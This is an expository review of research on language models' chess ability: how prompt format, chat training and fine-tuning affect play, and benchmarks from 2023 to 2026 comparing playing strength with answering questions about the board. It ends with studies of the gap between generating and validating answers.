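Slatton's rating of 1800 for OpenAI's completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was based on very few games. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) set out to reproduce it. On a budget of $100, Acher generated 878 games in which four OpenAI models played either Stockfish at weakened settings, with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000, or a program that picks any legal move at random.

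Acher gave the completion models a PGN header for an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far. The chat models tended to answer that prompt with explanations instead of moves, so Acher used a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell them that they were top grandmasters in a serious game, and then put each move in a separate message. In the sample that Acher published, even the model's own earlier moves are labeled as the user's.

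These are the results against Stockfish. The ratings count a game with an illegal output as a loss.

| Model | Format | Games | Games with an illegal output | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | game record | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | game record | 52 | 51 (98%) | none |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | none |

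Only six of the 70 outputs behind the strong completion model's 16% figure were ordinary moves that broke the rules. In 53 games the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which in PGN means that White has won. Nearly all of these came when the model was playing Black. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish, and White was clearly winning in 44. The header may have encouraged this output, since it listed the result as 1-0 from the start, whichever side the model played. In the other 11 games the model began a comment or left off the letter for the piece a pawn becomes on the last rank.

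That is about one such move in 3,800. Almost all of GPT-4's illegal outputs were real chess moves that the position did not allow, and it made about one such move in 150. Acher had also written code to repair GPT-4's pawn promotions but not the completion model's, so the comparison, if anything, favors GPT-4.

Acher also looked at other settings. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The completion model's estimated rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Users of the ChatGPT website can't see or change this setting, which makes ratings from games played there harder to compare. Changing the header made almost no difference. With jumbled grandmaster names and a small tournament in Rennes in place of the world championship, the rating was 1752. Acher concluded that there was no magic header, but both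 versions describe players rated above 2600. A header for two beginners would have been a better test of whether the players' stated strength matters.

Unusual positions had little effect on the completion model's play. After ten random opening moves, it made an illegal move in two of 73 games. Against the random opponent, it played 45 games without an illegal output, winning 44 and drawing one. GPT-4 scored almost as well in such games against that opponent, but 31% of its games ended in an illegal output.

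Acher described these results as the first solid evidence that chat training makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem. The evidence is weaker than that, because the two models differed in more than chat training, and OpenAI had not said what chess data either was trained on. A familiar format also cannot bring out a skill that a model never learned. The older completion model text-davinci-003 got the same kind of game record as the strong model, but its games lasted only 12 moves on average before something went wrong.

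### Stockfish's lowest level

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested a range of models, from a small open Llama model to OpenAI's chat models, against Stockfish at its lowest setting. At that level Stockfish gives pieces away and makes moves that look random, and a child who has played for a few months can beat it. Nearly every model lost badly, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then more than a year old, won. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) called this result surprising and the others largely expected.

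Several details of the setup make the losing models' results hard to interpret. If an OpenAI model failed to give a legal move in ten tries, Dynomight's program played a random one, so a lost game could include moves that the model never chose. The open models were quantised, which means their internal numbers were stored less precisely so that they would fit on a smaller computer. They also ran at temperature 0.7, while the OpenAI models ran at their default. These details seem unlikely to make a strong player lose to the weakest Stockfish, but nobody had measured their effect on chess.

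A more serious problem is that the prompt contained instructions, although some of the open models were base models. In a discussion Rauno started about the post, a reader objected that evaluators don't usually test base models this way and that the task should have been a plain completion. The objection is fair. The base models did badly at continuing a document that began with instructions to a chess player, and they might have done better with a bare game record.

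Dynomight also found that adding a single space to the end of a prompt such as "1. e4 e5 2." could make open models play much worse, even though the space doesn't change the chess. The likely reason is the way software splits text into tokens. It usually attaches a space to the front of the word that follows, so in an ordinary game record the token after "2." contains a space and the beginning of a move. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue with a move that has no space in front of it, a sequence that would be rare in its training data.

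Smaller failures of this kind are easy to miss. If one character can make a model's play collapse, then giving every model the same prompt is not a fair comparison, because the prompt may happen to suit one of them. The model that played best in Dynomight's comparison was also the one whose normal use was closest to continuing a game record.

### Repeating the game before moving

A week later, Dynomight's follow-up post, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, tested whether better prompting could improve the play of GPT-4o, a chat model that had lost badly in the first post. According to Willison's summary, GPT-4o ended up almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and two changes produced most of the improvement.

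One change to the prompt was to include three worked examples, each with a game so far and a legal next move. The other was to have the model repeat the entire game before giving its move. For example, given 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3, the model would answer 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 instead of just d6. The result is interesting because the repeated text adds no information to what was already in the user's message.

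The model probably learned most of its chess from game files, where each new move directly follows the record of earlier moves. In a chat, turn markers and perhaps an instruction come between them. If the model copies out the game first, the new move again follows a game record with the usual numbers and spaces. Repeating the game this way approximates completion in a chat model, even if the company that runs it offers no completion service. Each move takes longer, however, because the model has to write out a record that keeps growing.

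A rival explanation is that the model benefits from extra computation. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more if it writes 80 tokens before moving than if it answers at once. Some readers of the post thought that this was the whole effect, and that a written analysis of the position would help even more. Evidence from 2023 does not support their view, because a GPT-3.5 chat model made more illegal attempts when Kuo and colleagues had it reason before each move. But that was a weaker model, and its analysis contained false statements about the board, whereas a copied game record is usually correct. A cleaner test would have the model copy out non-chess text of the same length, or the same game in ordinary English. If only the original game record helped, extra computation would not be the explanation.

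Dynomight found that giving GPT-4o a list of the legal moves made it play worse, even though any player who uses such a list can avoid illegal moves. Such a list had helped in Hailey Collet's automated games, but Collet supplied it only after an illegal attempt and measured how many games were finished, not how good the moves were.

Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the results from prompting more convincing. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting does not change the model's weights, so GPT-4o had already learned whatever chess skill it showed with three examples and a repeated game record.

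### Fine-tuning the same model in different formats

If a chat model's only problem is that it doesn't recognise the task, a little training in the new format should fix it. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a project from a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested this idea on gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5. Its original title, *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, was changed after a reader complained that it overstated the findings.

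The test used three sets of human games. Each game was cut off at a random point after the opening moves, and the model was asked for the next move at temperature 1. Because every position came from a human game, one bad move by the model could not lead to a strange position and then to more bad moves, as it can when the model plays on.

The project measured the share of answers that were illegal moves and also regret, its name for how much worse a move is than Stockfish 16's choice. Average regret covers only legal moves, so if the model answers illegally in difficult positions under one prompt, those positions are left out and that prompt's average can be misleadingly low.

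Most of the prompts used one of two layouts. In the whole-record layout, a system message cast the model as a chess tutor, and a single user message gave all the moves so far in standard notation. In the move-by-move layout, the moves alternated between user and assistant messages, as if the two were playing. A variant of this layout wrote the moves as phrases such as "pawn to e4".

Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a move, the illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. If mistakes were independent of one another, a player with a 5% rate would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 13% of games. At 25%, this would happen in about one game in 100,000. The completion model, given a PGN header, had a rate of about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black, and at the higher rate it would get through 40 moves in about 90% of games. Small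 differences in this rate have a large effect over a long game, which may explain much of the disagreement in 2023 over whether ChatGPT "could play chess".

The effects of prompt changes were hard to predict. Asking for play at a 2000 Elo level made little difference, as did telling the model that it was playing White, which was false half the time. Adding a final line that asked for a move in algebraic notation without commentary helped a great deal. This fits poorly with the idea that the game record must come last, since the added line comes between the record and the answer.

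Examples of acceptable answers made the model play much worse, although Dynomight's examples later made GPT-4o play much better. Dynomight's examples showed a game together with a legal move in it, whereas the tutor prompt listed only three bare moves, "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#". The last is not correct notation, since a rook from the a-file that captures on d3 and gives checkmate is written "Raxd3#". The post does not explain the drop, but the malformed example is a plausible cause.

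With the best chat prompts, the chat model's regret was indistinguishable from the completion model's, so its legal moves were about as good. Its main problem was making illegal moves, which fits the stories of GPT-3.5 getting two queens ahead and then capturing its own piece.

The project then fine-tuned the model separately for each prompt using best-of-N, a method in which the model proposes several answers, a scoring step picks the best one, and training makes that answer more likely. The chess prompts differed only in layout.

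After fine-tuning, the whole-record prompts all gave nearly the same results, and details such as the final line and the bad examples no longer mattered much. The move-by-move prompts also gave results similar to each other, but they still produced clearly more illegal moves than the whole-record prompts. None of the fine-tuned models produced legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did without any extra training.

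The project also recorded how often each pair of models chose the same move, because two models could both be wrong 5% of the time and still play quite different chess. The five models trained on whole-record prompts agreed with one another more than any other group did. The models trained move by move agreed with those five less often than the *untrained* whole-record models did. So move-by-move training did not seem to lead more slowly to the same way of playing. The post takes this as a sign that the training failed to activate the chess behaviour reached with whole-record prompts.

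Noise could explain part of that pattern, because answers at temperature 1 are partly random and a model that errs more will agree less with every other model. But the untrained models were noisy too, and they still came closer to agreement.

Readers of the post raised good objections. The training may have used too few examples. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trained only a small set of added parameters, and training more of the model might have closed the gap. Fine-tuning results can vary a good deal with the settings and the random starting point. Chess may also be a special case, if GPT-3.5 had seen huge numbers of games in this exact notation and hardly any in other forms. These objections limit how far the finding extends to other tasks and methods, but the two layouts still differed under the same treatment.

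The chat models in Acher's table played move by move, which is the weaker layout, at least for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 might well have rated higher than 1305 if it had received the whole game record in one message.

### The rumour of a hidden engine

Many readers of Dynomight's first post had a simpler theory, that OpenAI had cheated. One commenter offered to bet that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was secretly sending positions to a chess engine. Dynomight was astonished at how many people believed this. The theory would explain why one old model could play when newer ones could not, and OpenAI published too little about its models for outsiders to check.

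The model's mistakes are the best evidence that its moves do not come from a chess engine. In the illegal moves that Acher examined by hand, the model moved pieces that were shielding their own king, jumped pieces over others and captured one of its own pawns. An engine does none of these things, even at its weakest setting, because it chooses from a list of legal moves. The model also sometimes answered with the start of a comment, which an engine would not do. One of these comments began with "Leko", the name of a Hungarian grandmaster, apparently the start of a reference to a game.

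The model's strength also varied in ways that make sense for a text predictor but not for an engine. Raising the temperature lowered its rating by more than 200 points. Carlini's absurd game records roughly halved its success at puzzles, which would not happen with an engine. It copied bad openings and could be led into losing in nine moves. It lost all six games that one sceptic ran against Stockfish.

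The theory could still be true if OpenAI called an engine only occasionally or deliberately made its moves worse, but everyone who knew would also have had to keep quiet, all for a model the company barely advertised. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that OpenAI gave this model extra training on chess. That would not be cheating, and it is one of the serious explanations for the whole pattern.

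### Damage, access or training data

Three explanations have been under discussion since 2023. Chat training may have damaged the models' chess skill, the chat format may interfere with a skill that is still intact, or the models may have been trained on different amounts of chess.

The only firm statement on training data is in an appendix on chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), where OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thought this explained why no other company's model had shown a talent for chess by late 2024. That is plausible, and it would also fit text-davinci-003 if that older model had trained on less chess. The 1800 cutoff is not good evidence about why Acher measured a rating of about 1750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI has not described that model's training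 data, and because the cutoff is a minimum, so the players' average rating was higher.

The statement makes a pure data explanation harder to defend. GPT-4 had trained on well-chosen games in the right notation, yet in chat it still played about 400 points below the completion model. Data also can't explain differences within one model. GPT-3.5's rate of illegal moves was 5% with one prompt and 25% with another, and GPT-4o went from losing to the weakest Stockfish to playing nearly as well as the completion model. Some kind of blocked access is the only one of the three explanations that works for those cases.

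It is less clear whether chat training also does lasting damage. It did not erase GPT-4o's chess skill, since prompting could bring it back. And gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well even though OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so that kind of training does not have to ruin a model's chess. But about 5% of the GPT-3.5 chat model's moves were illegal even with the best prompt, and fine-tuning never made its moves legal as often as the completion model's. Lasting damage could explain this gap, but so could the chat format, which all of those tests used.

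The evidence on this point conflicts. A commenter pointed Dynomight to a post by an OpenAI employee about fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess. Dynomight read it as saying that 100 examples were enough to bring the chat model up to the level of the completion model. If so, the chat model's only problem was accessing its chess ability, and the fine-tuning project used a poorer method or a stricter measure. The reports may be compatible, since the project had found the two models' legal moves indistinguishable in quality before any training. Someone who looked mainly at playing strength could have seen the gap close while the illegal moves continued.

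Testing the same chat model on a bare game record, without the markers that separate user and assistant turns, would have settled much of this. OpenAI did not let the public run its chat models that way, and the open models that could be run without markers did not play chess well enough to be worth testing.

The Hacker News user tromp suggested giving gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct 1,000 random legal positions that no real game would produce and counting its illegal moves. This is a sensible test of whether a model has learned the rules or only the habits of good players, but a random position comes without a game record, and this model needed one. Inventing moves to reach the position would also have changed the model's play, as Carlini's puzzles showed. Acher's games with ten random opening moves are probably as close to this test as anyone could get.

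The experiment can no longer be run on the original model, whose shutdown date has passed. Newer models complicate the question because many of them reason at length before answering, so they write most of the text just before the move themselves. Chess benchmarks that include such models still find that results vary widely with the form of the conversation.

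## Chess benchmarks that test playing and answering questions

The strongest language models of 2025 and 2026 play chess and answer questions about it much better than the models of 2023 did. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 97% of basic questions about the board correctly in one benchmark, and two later models have estimated playing ratings above 2000. It is harder to say whether the gap between playing and answering has closed, because ratings for one model can differ by a thousand points between studies and most benchmarks test only one of the two skills.

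### Playing strength

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) compares Queen, a small chess model developed by the group at Princeton, with three general-purpose models. It estimates their ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess at 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 1822 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, and the median FIDE Master, two titles lower, is rated 2470.

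Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines with ratings from 1978 to 2865. Half the games started from 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and half from 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6. On every turn, the prompt gave the current and earlier positions in FEN and asked for a written analysis followed by the best move. The models reasoned at length before writing the analysis. This format was very different from the bare game record that had produced the best play in 2023.

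Thirty-two games is a small sample, but a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2201 would score about 10 points out of 32 against these engines, and a player rated 2071 would score about 7.5. Gemini's lead over Sol is therefore a difference of about 2.5 points in 32 games. Each model's rating has a margin of error of roughly 175 Elo points in either direction.

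ChessBench, a website that rates language models at chess, had put a preview version of the same Gemini model at only 1149 in July, the highest rating on its list. These figures are second-hand, from a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and jonathan (2026) posted on a blog in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. If 1149 and 2201 were on the same scale, the higher-rated player would lose only about one point in 400 games against the lower-rated one.

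Illegal moves probably explain only part of the difference. The longer version of the summary, *ChessBench* (2026), gives each model a "coherence" score, the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves. Gemini scored 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Even if it forfeited all of those games and won the rest, its rating would be 1149 only if its opponents averaged about 900. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, but its rating was lower than Gemini's, at 1029. The two studies may also have used different prompts, amounts of reasoning and quite different rating scales.

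### How the conversation affects the score

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, measured how much such differences in set-up can matter. They tested more than 50 models, which had to play by issuing commands. Each turn begins a new conversation with no record of the game. The model can ask to see the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move in coordinate notation, in which Nf3 might be g1f3. It loses if it fails three times in a row to give a valid command, or if it uses ten exchanges without moving.

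The opponent in the main test picks legal moves at random. Models with special training in reasoning won 45% of their games against it on average. The others won 0.7%, and lost 72% because they broke the rules of the conversation. GPT-4o never broke them, but it drew 90% of its games, which lasted 195 half-moves on average. The limit was 200, so it seems that GPT-4o usually drew because it failed to checkmate its opponent in time.

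OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, did well enough to go on to play against a real engine and received a rating of 758 on a scale based on chess.com. This is 1,400 points below the Princeton ratings, but the gap doesn't measure progress because the models, scale, reasoning setting and format all differ.

Kolasani and colleagues then varied the set-up for two reasoning models, again running 30 games against the random player for each version. Scores are percentages of the available points, with a draw worth half a point.

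| Set-up | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the board drawn in chess symbols | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board drawn in ordinary keyboard characters | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Board as FEN | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Earlier moves added | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Legal moves never available | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, moving the only command | 96.7 | 71.7 |

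Changing the board from chess symbols to FEN produced a format gap in the strict sense for o4-mini, whose score rose from 22 to 28.5 points out of 30. With so few games, chance alone can easily move a score by several percentage points, but a difference this large is probably real. Grok 3 Mini scored almost the same with either format.

Part of the apparent weakness at chess in this benchmark comes from trouble with the interaction protocol. Removing the option to request a list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini badly but seemed to help o4-mini, which did better still when the prompt included the list from the start. The list itself was therefore not the problem for o4-mini, but having to request it may have been, because every command is another chance to make a mistake. Kolasani and colleagues also found signs that a strong reasoner that handles the protocol poorly can benefit from a partner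 model that follows instructions well.

ChessBench's most striking result may have a similar cause. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. The summary cites this as evidence that the model does not maintain an adequate internal board. But 27% of its moves were still illegal, and losing track of the board can't explain those, because the model only had to copy a move from the list. The 8% is also remarkably low, given that GPT-3.5 gave legal moves about three-quarters of the time even with poor chat prompts. Some of the failures may come from how the model wrote its moves or how the software read them.

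### Questions about the board

In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) argue that most chess tests of language models are too narrow. One of their examples is the Kaggle Game Arena, from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, in which models play complete games against each other and only the outcome counts. This can rank models, but it does not show whether a losing model misread the board or read it correctly and chose a bad plan.

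*ChessQA* instead tests models with 3,500 questions across 50 tasks in five categories, and gives every position as FEN. The examples below for the first two categories are illustrations in the benchmark's format.

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | After 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3, list the legal moves of the piece on b8. (b8a6, b8c6) |
| Motifs | 600 | Find every piece that cannot move without exposing its king. (b4>c3>e1, for a bishop on b4 that pins a knight on c3 to the king on e1) |
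| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the best move in a puzzle from Lichess. |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the number closest to Stockfish's evaluation: −400, −200, 0, 200 or 400 centipawns. |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose which of four human comments describes the move just played. |

The Structural category comes closest to the questions that people asked chat models in 2023. Its eleven tasks include listing every piece with its square and listing all legal moves. Three tasks test state tracking. The model gets a FEN and a series of 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 half-moves, and must write the exact resulting FEN. A list of legal moves is marked wrong if it omits even one, and a model that puts every piece on the right square still fails a state-tracking item if it miscounts the moves since the last capture.

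With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 answered 97% of the Structural items correctly. Wen and colleagues report results by category rather than by task, but GPT-5 made about 33 mistakes across 1,100 items, with 100 items per task. Even if every mistake came from the task with the longest move sequences, GPT-5 would have tracked the board correctly in about two-thirds of that task's items.

GPT-5 was much weaker at Position Judgment, where it scored 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models averaged 17.4% on Short Tactics, the hardest category for them as a group. Only four of the 23 runs, which covered 15 models with and without reasoning, scored above 50% on the whole benchmark.

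Turning on reasoning mode raised overall scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the models tested both ways. GPT-5 improved by more than that, from 44.0% to 79.3%. The prompts asked for step-by-step analysis in both conditions, so models could write out some analysis before answering even with reasoning off. GPT-5 generated about 1,200 tokens per question with reasoning off and 9,100 with it on.

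Some of the remaining mistakes came from misreading the FEN. In one position, the sixth rank was p2bp1Np, which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 placed the knight on f6. It therefore missed that Black's queen attacked the knight, which had a pawn behind it, and reported a similar but nonexistent attack on the f-file.

Wen and colleagues tested how much such misreading matters by adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, although the FEN already contained this information. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the 50 tasks is to produce exactly that list, but it could account for at most three points of either gain. Changing the sample answers in the prompt had almost no effect. For these two models, how the prompt presented the position mattered much more than details of the instructions.

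### Rebuilding the board from the moves

*ChessQA* tests state tracking only from a FEN in the middle of a game. In PGN2FEN, a benchmark that Aidan Cooper published in May 2025, the model receives the moves of a game and must give the exact final FEN. Jenner gave Bing a similar task in 2023. According to Wen and colleagues, PGN2FEN exposes failures to reconstruct the position after long sequences of moves.

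Exact-match scoring penalizes a misplaced queen and a wrong move counter equally. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes an alternative by Harang and colleagues, which compares the legal continuations from the model's position with those from the true one. Under that measure, a wrong move counter should count as a small error and a missing queen as a large one.

Walker and Lyons trained small models from scratch on ten million Lichess games to give the complete position after every move. On human games, models with about 18 million parameters did nearly as well as models more than twice that size. On random legal games of the same length, the larger models still differed in performance. A model can partly rely on which arrangements are common in human games, so a test like PGN2FEN may overstate a model's ability if it uses only such games. Random legal games also avoid the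 problem with tromp's proposed test of random positions, because they produce strange positions with a full record of moves.

### The same position as FEN and as a description

Hu and colleagues tested how format affects a model's judgement of a chess position. They asked six models to evaluate 500 positions from real games in centipawns, once from the FEN and once from a description in words. A program generated each description from the FEN, so both contained the same information. The description gave the side to move and the square of every piece, as in "King g1; Rook f1, a1; Bishop g5, b5", so the model did not have to count empty squares.

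A pair counted as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94.4%, DeepSeek Chat on 93.0%, Kimi K2 Turbo on 88.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 59.8% and Grok 4.1 Fast on 54.2%. When Kimi answered both times, its evaluations were always within 300 centipawns. Its other pairs lacked at least one answer, and many of its calls failed across the study because of limits on the service.

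The high figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the positions came from the first 4 to 10 moves of a game, when the two sides are often nearly level. A model that answered 0 every time would be perfectly consistent. The average differences are more informative. GPT-5.1's evaluation changed by an average of 48 centipawns between the two formats, and differed from Stockfish's by an average of 112 centipawns when the model was given the FEN. Gemini 2.5 Flash's evaluation changed by an average of 261 centipawns between formats, more than its average distance from Stockfish's (200). Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between repeated answers.

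Hu and colleagues tested whether models give a chess position the same evaluation after it is rotated by 180 degrees, which moves a piece on a1 to h8. They used positions without pawns. Only pawns and castling depend on which end of the board a player starts from, so without them the rotated position is worth exactly as much as the original. Each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs, and DeepSeek Chat's were for 1.6%.

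The test measures whether a model treats two different positions as equal when they have the same value. A failure is not a format gap, because both positions are in FEN and the pieces stand on different squares.

The failures are still partly related to reading the position. The six models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, nearly always calling the position illegal. In 818 cases, they said that one side had more than one king, which was never true. Because a FEN starts from Black's side, rotation often puts the white king near the beginning. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models are used to the normal order and misread the unfamiliar one.

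The test also has weaknesses. The original positions were already strange, because a program had played random moves and then removed all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, castling was possible before the rotation but not after it, so the two positions in those pairs were only approximately equivalent. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason and was consistent on only 3.6% of the rotated pairs. But it is one model, and its design and training also differ from the others', so its result isn't enough to show what reasoning contributes.

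### Whether the 2023 pattern survives

In 2023, Bing could continue a chess game sensibly but could not list the pieces correctly. On *ChessQA*, GPT-5 with reasoning on makes few mistakes about where the pieces are or how they move but many about who is winning, which is more like a human player's pattern of errors. Simple questions about the board are no longer the weak point, at least for this model in this setting.

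The Princeton study is the best source for comparing how well the same models play and explain chess. Besides the games, Bhaskar and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles and checked both its first move and the whole line of play it predicted. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected winning chances by at least ten percentage points. They also had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the ideas in each explanation from 1 to 5.

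| Model | Estimated rating | First move without a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Grade for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

The weakest player of the three also gives the worst explanations, so none of these models shows the sharp split of 2023. The explanations still contain errors. In the grading instructions, a 3 means the explanation is generally right but has serious mistakes about the themes of the position, and a 4 means only a few terms are wrong. Sol's lead over Gemini in this column is weak evidence, because Sol graded its own explanations.

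Written reasoning may have brought playing and answering together. It made GPT-3.5 play worse in Kuo and colleagues' games, but newer models make fewer false statements about the board. GPT-5 begins some of its published *ChessQA* answers by listing the pieces and their squares. One list is entirely correct, while another puts a black rook on c4, where the FEN has a pawn. If a model picks its move from a list like this, it has to correctly identify what is on f3 before it can play well, as a person does.

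If that explanation is right, models now play well by reasoning in words, and the old gap could still appear whenever a model has to answer immediately. GPT-5's score fell from 79.3% to 44.0% without its reasoning mode, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The fall could also be due to losing the extra computation that a longer answer provides, and the overall score combines simple questions about the pieces with puzzles that are hard for anyone to solve quickly.

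The results for models without reasoning training in *LLM CHESS* are inconclusive too. These models played very badly, but they were never given a game record to continue. Even the version that included earlier moves was a conversation with commands, and Kolasani and colleagues tested it on only two models, both trained to reason.

None of these studies tests one recent model on the same positions in all three formats (a bare game record, FEN and a direct question about the pieces), with reasoning on and off. *ChessQA* does not ask its questions with only a game record or cover the three models that the Princeton group rated. Bhaskar and colleagues used one prompt for all the general-purpose models, so it is unknown how much Gemini's rating of 2201 would change if the model only had to continue the game.

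## The gap between doing and describing outside chess

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with this contradiction and then measures how often models disagree with their own answers. Models can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to use the scheme.

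Studies of this gap give a model two tasks that seem to need the same knowledge. The two tasks are rarely equally hard, and most objections to the studies are based on that difference.

### Producing an answer and judging it

Li and colleagues call the first prompt the generator and the second the validator. The generator asks for an answer, and the validator asks the same model whether that answer is right. They could have counted how often the validator approves, but a model that always answered "correct" would then score 100%. So they added a random variable r. If r = 1, the generator prompt asks for a right answer, and if r = −1 it asks for a wrong one. Write g(x, r) for what the model produces from input x, and v for its verdict, with 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The pair is consistent if

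v(x, g(x, r)) = r.

The model has to approve the answers it generated as correct and reject the ones it generated as incorrect. In half of the tasks, the validator instead chooses between two texts shown in random order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both formats.

In one arithmetic item, the model is prompted for a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and it writes 80167 and 98815. When it is shown the question with 80167 in a separate prompt and asked whether the computation is correct, it consistently answers "True."

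| Task | What the model writes | What it then judges | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or wrong answer to a sum | Whether the computation is correct | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | An equation with one number changed to reach, or miss, a new total | Whether the equation is correct | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Question answering | A right and a misleading answer to a factual question | Which answer is right | 95.3% | 79.9% |
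| Style transfer | A rewrite of a sentence, for example a funnier one | Which version is funnier | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Prompt prioritization | A text that fits a given persona despite a conflicting task | Which persona is likelier to have written it | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | none | 51.6% |

GPT-4 has no score for harmful questions because it gave the same stock reply whatever the prompt asked for. Its average over the other five tasks was 75.8%.

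A low consistency score doesn't show whether the model failed to produce a correct answer or failed to judge it. One plan-arithmetic item starts from 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks for a single change that makes the total 52, which is to replace the 4 with a 1. A model that can't find the change but correctly rejects its own failed attempt counts as inconsistent, even though its judgement was sound. This seems to have happened often. Checking a sum is easier than finding one, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, got 97% of its judgements right in plan arithmetic but only 44% of its answers. In style transfer the difference was reversed, with 89% of rewrites acceptable and 75% of judgements right. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half the judgements right, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in plan arithmetic.

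Consistency does not guarantee correct answers either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on its own output, keeping only the pairs in which generator and validator agreed. Average consistency rose from 65% to 94% over three rounds, while training on all the pairs did not help. Accuracy mostly improved as well. In plan arithmetic, however, it rose from 44% to 63% after the first round but fell back to 48% after the third, when consistency had reached 97%. One possible reason is that the validator prompt tests only whether the equation is true, not whether the model changed exactly one number.

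*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) makes a larger claim, about how models differ from people. Let g be a measure of how well someone produces answers to a task t, and u a measure of how well they understand such answers. The hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε.

A person who writes as well as the model would understand what they wrote better than the model does, by a sizeable margin ε.

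The study tests understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same task twice, once by writing an answer and once by picking the right one from a list. The test used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. Paid online workers judged the written answers, including ones by people, and also did the picking task. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on seven both models did. The difficulty of the wrong options mattered a great deal. On XSUM, a summarization dataset, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the other options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate in both conditions.

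In the interrogative test, the model writes a passage and then answers questions about it. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house, mentioned years of sketching designs, and then answered that they had sketched only one. Both models often got questions about their own passages wrong, and people who read the same passages did better.

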